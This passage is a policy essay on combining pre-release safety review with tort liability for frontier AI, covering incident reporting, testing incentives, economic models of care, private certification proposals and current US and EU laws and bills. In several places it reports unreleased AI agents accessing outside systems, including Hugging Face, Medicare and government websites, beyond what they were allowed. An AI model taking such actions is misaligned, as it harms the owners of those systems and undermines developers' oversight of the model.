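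OpenAI's search counts against a simple version of Ramakrishnan's argument. The company says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. In 200 days that would come to $100 million, as much as the American government's testing centre might one day receive in a year. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would be unlikely to spend so much to find victims who didn't know they had been affected. However, the search began after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny, and the company might not have searched otherwise.

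A later breach, of a New South Wales government system, shows that faster disclosure was possible. OpenAI had begun to monitor models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and it told the state government within 48 hours. By then it had strong reasons to disclose quickly, so the improvement doesn't explain why it was slow the first time.

A single disclosed case also can't show how often companies stay silent. If another developer had found a similar breach and kept quiet, or had never searched for one, the breach would go uncounted. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without access to the transcripts.

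### A legal duty to report incidents

Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations, whereas the company had been trying to work out its own standard for voluntary disclosures. Australia is considering a reporting duty and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting duty makes it risky for a developer to stay silent, even if no victim ever sues. But on its own it applies only to what the developer knows, so a developer could avoid reporting by not looking for problems. The duty works better if the law also requires developers to monitor their agents and keep records.

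The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But it defines a serious incident mainly by the harm that results, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that reads non-public statistics and leaves a small test file on a server has probably caused none of these harms. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether an internal agent that ends up on a government website counts as either.

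The code of practice that accompanies the Act also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the developer must first judge whether a breach was serious. These definitions fit injuries better than near misses, from which regulators could learn the most about catastrophes that haven't happened. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York have also passed laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents.

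A government that receives reports needs someone to read them promptly. The Medicare email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and was not read until the next day's routine inbox check, 36 hours later. If a model had still been attacking other systems, that delay could have mattered more than the company's choice of words.

### Tests that could block a release

Review can discourage investigation in much the same way as liability. Suppose a free test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would delay a release by four weeks, at a cost to the developer of $500 million. If the developer released the model with the flaw, it would expect to lose $200 million in damages and customers. It compares

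Expected cost of finding the flaw: 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million

Expected loss avoided: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million

A developer that considers only its own finances will not run the test. Direct evidence of this behavior would be hard to find, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results. But OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer sometimes runs tests that lead it to hold back a release.

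A regulator, unlike a court, can require a test before a product is released. A drug company that skips a required trial doesn't get its drug approved, so it can't sell it. An AI developer subject only to liability can skip a test, release the model and perhaps never face a lawsuit.

A regulator can demand only the tests it has thought of. Developers might avoid exploring unfamiliar dangers, since a discovery could lead to a new requirement for every later model. They could also run a required test half-heartedly. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a low token limit made a capable model look much weaker than it was. Independent testers who choose their own methods would make half-hearted testing harder, provided the developer can't punish them for unfavorable findings by refusing access to its next model.

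A developer's willingness to test also depends on what happens after a bad result. If the developer in the example could fix the flaw for $5 million without delaying the release, the expected cost of finding it would fall from $50 million to $500,000, and the developer would gladly run the test. A rule that automatically blocks a release after any bad result gives developers the strongest reason to avoid testing. They have less to fear from a rule that requires them to run the test, report what they find and fix what they can, and that blocks a release only if they can't control a danger.

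## Using review and liability together

Whether AI needs both review and liability depends partly on whether they prevent the same harms. Suppose that, out of a hundred dangerous flaws, review alone would lead developers to fix sixty and the threat of damages alone would lead them to fix fifty. If all fifty are among the sixty, adding liability to review fixes no more flaws. If twenty of the fifty are flaws that reviewers miss, using both fixes eighty.

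Safety review and liability can each make the other work better or worse. If a regulator makes developers keep test records, injured people can use those records to prove their case. A lawsuit can also reveal a danger that testers then learn to look for. But a jury may excuse a careless developer because its model passed a test, and a developer that fears lawsuits may test less.

Shavell's argument for using both was that some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay. Later economists found reasons that don't depend on either problem.

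### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Under a negligence rule, a company has to guess how much care a court would consider reasonable. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) showed that this uncertainty can make companies choose the wrong amount of care, and that a safety standard set in advance can correct the mistake.

The earlier developer's model has a flaw that could cause $10 million of harm, and society does best if the developer spends $200,000 on care. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would accept no spending, a 20% chance that it would require $100,000 and a 40% chance that it would require $450,000. The weighted average is $200,000, so the developer expects courts to be right on average.

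| Spent on care | Expected harm | Chance of losing in court | Developer's expected cost | Chance of losing if regulators require $100,000 | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | 60% | $600,000 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | 40% | $300,000 | 67% | $433,000 |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% | $320,000 | 67% | $400,000 |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | 40% | $400,000 | 67% | $467,000 |
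| $450,000 | Under $250,000 | 0% | $450,000 | 0% | $450,000 |

With no official minimum, the developer spends only $100,000. Another $100,000 would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, but the developer would save only 40% of that, or $80,000, because it expects to win the other cases.

If regulators require the developer to spend at least $100,000, it knows that no court will accept less. Kolstad and his co-authors assume that the remaining possibilities become proportionally more likely, so the chance that a court will require $450,000 rises from 40% to 67%. The developer's best choice is now to spend $200,000, even though it was already meeting the minimum.

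A minimum of $200,000 would be too high, because the developer would expect every court to require $450,000 and would spend that much to avoid liability. This illustrates the paper's most surprising result, that regulators should set the minimum below the ideal level of care when companies also face negligence suits.

The result depends heavily on how courts react to the minimum. A court that would have accepted no spending might now require the official $100,000. The developer would then still have a 40% chance of losing, and would keep spending $100,000 unless regulators required $200,000. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) described its main claim as a conjecture and set out to complete it.

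Uncertainty about what courts will require can also make companies too careful. If the developer knew that courts would require either $190,000 or $210,000, it would spend $210,000, because the last $20,000 would remove an even chance of paying for the whole harm. An official minimum can make this excessive caution worse. The case for adding one is strongest when companies have little idea what courts will require. An earlier version of the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), contrasts genetic engineering, then a new technology, with car accidents, where courts had decided thousands of similar cases. Frontier AI is much closer to genetic engineering, because courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care is, even for chatbots.

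The paper's model leaves out bankruptcy and assumes that regulators make no mistakes. The paper suggests relying on regulation alone if victims have no chance of winning a lawsuit, as with a new danger that people suspect could be catastrophic, or a loss so small that each victim may not notice it. Both examples resemble AI harms for which liability works badly.

Another reason to combine review and liability is that damages compensate victims only in part for some harms, such as death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* studies such cases where victims can also affect their own exposure to the danger. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in these cases and that adding safety standards may be the best policy.

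### When approval should replace lawsuits

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) argue that it is sometimes better to give up liability. They model a company with a new product that may be good or bad for society. The company pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. The company abandons the product if the results are bad enough, and the product goes on sale if they are good enough. Sales then produce further evidence, which may lead to the product's withdrawal.

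The company earns the same amount from a bad product as from a good one, so without government intervention it would start selling immediately and never stop. A government can make it pay for every month a bad product stays on sale, order it to withdraw the product, or require approval before release.

Full liability would be enough if the company collected all the benefit of a good product, because the company would then face the same gains and losses as society and would test, release and withdraw the product at the right times. But other people usually receive some of the benefit. Suppose an AI model earns its developer $10 million a month. Society gains $15 million a month, including the developer's earnings, if the model is safe, and loses $20 million a month if it is dangerous.

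Under full liability, the developer would pay $30 million for each month that a dangerous model stayed on sale, leaving it with a $20 million loss. It would then bear all of society's loss but receive only two-thirds of the gain, so it would withdraw the model too readily. A charge of $23.3 million would reduce its loss to two-thirds of society's, and it would withdraw the model at the right time. But it would still pay for too little testing, because it would have less at stake than society. Henry and colleagues find that the best charge is always lower than full liability when other people share in the benefits.

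Approval lets a regulator decide when a product goes on sale and when it is withdrawn, but the company still decides how long to keep paying for tests on a product that looks unpromising. Suppose the regulator approves a model once it is 90% likely to be safe and never withdraws it.

| Monthly gain to society from a safe model | Developer's expected monthly gain after approval | Society's expected monthly gain after approval | How long the developer tests |
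|---|---|---|---|
| $11 million | $10 million | $7.9 million | Too long, because it ignores the harm a dangerous model would do |
| $15 million | $10 million | $11.5 million | Not long enough, because others get much of the benefit |

When a safe model is worth $11 million, a liability charge of $21 million a month for dangerous models would reduce the developer's expected gain to $7.9 million, the same as society's. Liability and approval together then lead to the right decisions. When a safe model is worth $15 million, any liability would make the developer give up even sooner. Henry and colleagues conclude that approval should protect companies from lawsuits when others gain enough from a good product. To encourage companies to develop such products, the regulator should also approve them more readily and be slower to withdraw them.

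American courts have ruled both ways on whether federal approval of a product protects its maker from lawsuits under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval of a medical device could protect its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug and its label did not protect the drug company. Henry and colleagues cite a count in which the court sided with the companies in roughly half of such cases.

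Their argument would support legal protection for AI developers if customers and the public receive much more of the benefit than developers do. That is plausible, especially if competition keeps prices low, but nobody has measured it well. A government could also subsidise testing, which Henry and colleagues say would weaken the case for lenient approval.

The paper's model fits steady harms better than catastrophes. In its main version, a bad product does some damage each month, and withdrawing it ends the damage. But a developer can't withdraw published weights, and a pandemic could do all its damage at once. According to the paper, if harm comes as a single event, liability won't make the company withdraw the product afterwards, so the regulator must order it to. The model also assumes that test results are public. If a developer can hide bad results, protection from lawsuits removes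 one of the few ways to make it disclose them.

### Certification in return for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license several private organisations to write safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

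A developer would lose the protection for behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable for harm done by models it was using itself. OpenAI could therefore have joined the scheme and still faced lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face.

Ball compares AI models to telephones and electricity. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because a phone network has so many uses that its owner can't be responsible for all of them. He also thinks lawsuits compensate people inefficiently. By the estimates he cites, about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the American programme for vaccine injuries. And he worries that one bad ruling by a judge or jury without technical expertise could delay the whole American AI industry.

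The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI developer can train its model to refuse many harmful requests, while a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one before it happens. Ball would answer that the private auditors should insist on such precautions.

When a certificate protects a developer from liability, the auditors may be the only ones who would insist on a safeguard. For example, a safeguard might cost $15 million and prevent $20 million of expected damages from misuse. A developer that expected to pay those damages would buy it, but a protected developer would buy it only if the auditors required it. A weak certificate is therefore worse than no certificate, because it removes the threat of damages without replacing it with proper review.

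Developers would also have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Ball's main defence is that the commission could revoke a negligent auditor's licence, and all of the auditor's clients would then lose their protection. Suppose a lenient auditor saves each client $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost a client $500 million. The threat would deter developers only if the auditor had more than a 4% chance of losing its licence each year. The commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, since that would also hurt careful developers. And unless clients also lost protection for past harm, the people injured in the disaster that exposed the auditor's negligence would still be unable to sue.

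Aviation shows why keeping liability can help when review is weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers do much of the certification of their own aircraft. Henry and colleagues quote a 2015 government audit in which one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions. The agency certified Boeing's 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight. Two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the victims' families could still seek damages despite the certification. If certification had blocked those claims, Boeing would have had one less reason to find mistakes that the certification missed.

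Ball's exchange also depends on how much liability it would remove. Suppose a developer's models cause $40 million of harm through misuse each year and certification costs $10 million. If victims recover 15% of their losses, the developer expects to pay them $6 million, so it won't join. If they recover half, it expects to pay $20 million and will join. Victims of AI misuse currently have a poor chance of winning in court, so a government that wants developers to volunteer for review may first have to make these lawsuits easier to win.

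What counts as misuse is also not always clear, as the dispute over Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT shows. Under Ball's proposal, OpenAI and the Raine family might argue for years about whether the protection applied, before a court considered whether OpenAI had been careless.

Ball suggests milder versions. One would protect developers from liability only when an incident caused less than, say, $500 million of damage. Developers would keep their present incentive to prevent a $2 billion cyberattack, but preventing $100 million attacks would depend entirely on auditors, even though a large developer could easily pay for the damage. In another version, courts would presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. This would preserve some threat of damages, though Ball expects that fewer developers would join.

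A presumption can still be too strong. Lemley objected to courts presuming that patents were valid even when the examiner had never seen the evidence against them. A court could avoid this mistake by giving a certificate weight only for the dangers the auditor had tested for. A developer whose model had passed a thorough test for help with biological weapons would get some credit in a lawsuit over a biological attack, but none in a lawsuit over a suicide.

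### Choosing which developers to review

Examining every AI model closely would waste money, so most proposals reserve heavy review for frontier models. Many laws and bills identify these models by how much computation developers use to train them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Legislators had amended the bill to add a minimum training cost of $100 million, so that it wouldn't cover ordinary models as computation became cheaper.

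*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training computation is becoming a poor guide to danger. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems when given more time. A threshold based on training doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below California's threshold.

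Training is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, restart a failed training run, or keep training a model after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could differ on whether these count as training, and that developers could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

They would therefore base the requirements on a company's size, measured for example by its yearly spending on AI research or computation. This would cover five to ten American companies. A regulator could look at everything such a company does, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models. Such a review could have covered the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare website.

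A company-wide review can't replace tests of individual models. An auditor may find that a developer has excellent procedures without learning whether its newest model can help someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow tests of individual models as part of the company-wide review. Their proposal is mainly about which companies the law covers.

Reserving heavy review for large companies and relying on liability for the rest works poorly when a small company has a dangerous model. A start-up worth $20 million might download a powerful model, remove its safeguards and sell the result. It would be too small for heavy review and unable to pay for a large disaster, so neither review nor liability would restrain it much. The law could also require heavy review of any model that does well on a cheap test of dangerous abilities, whoever owns it. Compulsory insurance could help too.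 Without such measures, reviewers have to concentrate on the original developer and ask what others could do with the model's weights once the developer had published them.

### How actual laws and bills divide the work

No law in the table below requires a regulator's approval before every release of a frontier model. Europe has the most developed combination of review and liability. In the United States, state laws require developers to disclose safety information, and Congress is still considering several federal bills and drafts.

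| Law or proposal | Review required | Power to block release | Who pays for harm | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Other laws decide | No protection for developers |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | None | None | Manufacturers of defective products, including software, even if they were careful | Easier for victims to prove their case |
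| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | None | Existing tort law decides | No protection for developers |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed outside organisations check developers | Apparently only when a catastrophe is imminent | Presumably existing tort law | None described by its sponsors |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Developers take part in a federal testing programme | Yes, if a developer refuses to take part | Existing tort law decides | No protection for developers |
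| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators check developers and models | A federal judge can halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | Presumably existing tort law | None described in a law firm's summary |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | None described | None described | Developers, in more cases | Easier for third parties to sue |

The two European laws support each other. The revised directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Breaking a safety rule can therefore make a company easier to sue, though compliance gives it no general protection from liability. The directive covers death, injury,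 and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it would do little for a company that lost business after a cyberattack.

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its July 2026 rate of sales. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and the FRONTIER Act would have the federal government take over all three states' rules.

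Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Like Ball's proposal, it would license competing private organisations to check developers and let the government revoke those licences. Unlike his, it would make the checks compulsory, so it doesn't need to offer developers legal protection to persuade them to join. Fathom (2026), a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

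Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. The findings would help Congress decide whether to create a stronger system later, but a bad test result would not by itself stop a release.

Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend the model. The judge could halt it only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and if it could cost more than $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than fifty people. The danger would also have to come from a biological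 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

These limits roughly match the earlier comparison, since liability can handle losses that a large developer can pay for. But the bill would also need to say how likely the disaster has to be, perhaps with a lower bar for larger losses. If the government had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, it couldn't stop a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion loss, although the expected harm is $500 million. If any chance were enough, the government could ask a judge to halt almost every frontier model. Congress also has reason to examine the limits closely because Anthropic would be subject to its own bill.

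Other proposals concentrate on liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks the same day. Trahan is therefore sponsoring both compulsory outside checks and easier lawsuits, instead of offering developers one in exchange for the other.

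Some Republicans want more liability too. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would expose developers to negligence and strict liability claims for financial losses as well as injuries, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want companies to face civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. This is almost the opposite of the protection Ball proposes.

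The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act by then and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats will have to be reintroduced.

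The wording of a federal override could matter as much for lawsuits as for state regulators. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court protected the device maker because Congress had forbidden states to add their own requirements, and the court counted duties under state tort law as requirements. The larger package that the FRONTIER Act came from would suspend, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. If a federal law used similar language, a developer could argue that a negligence suit over its training methods was also a state requirement. Congress could then unintentionally protect developers from some lawsuits without requiring them to pass a review first. A sentence in the law preserving tort claims would prevent this.
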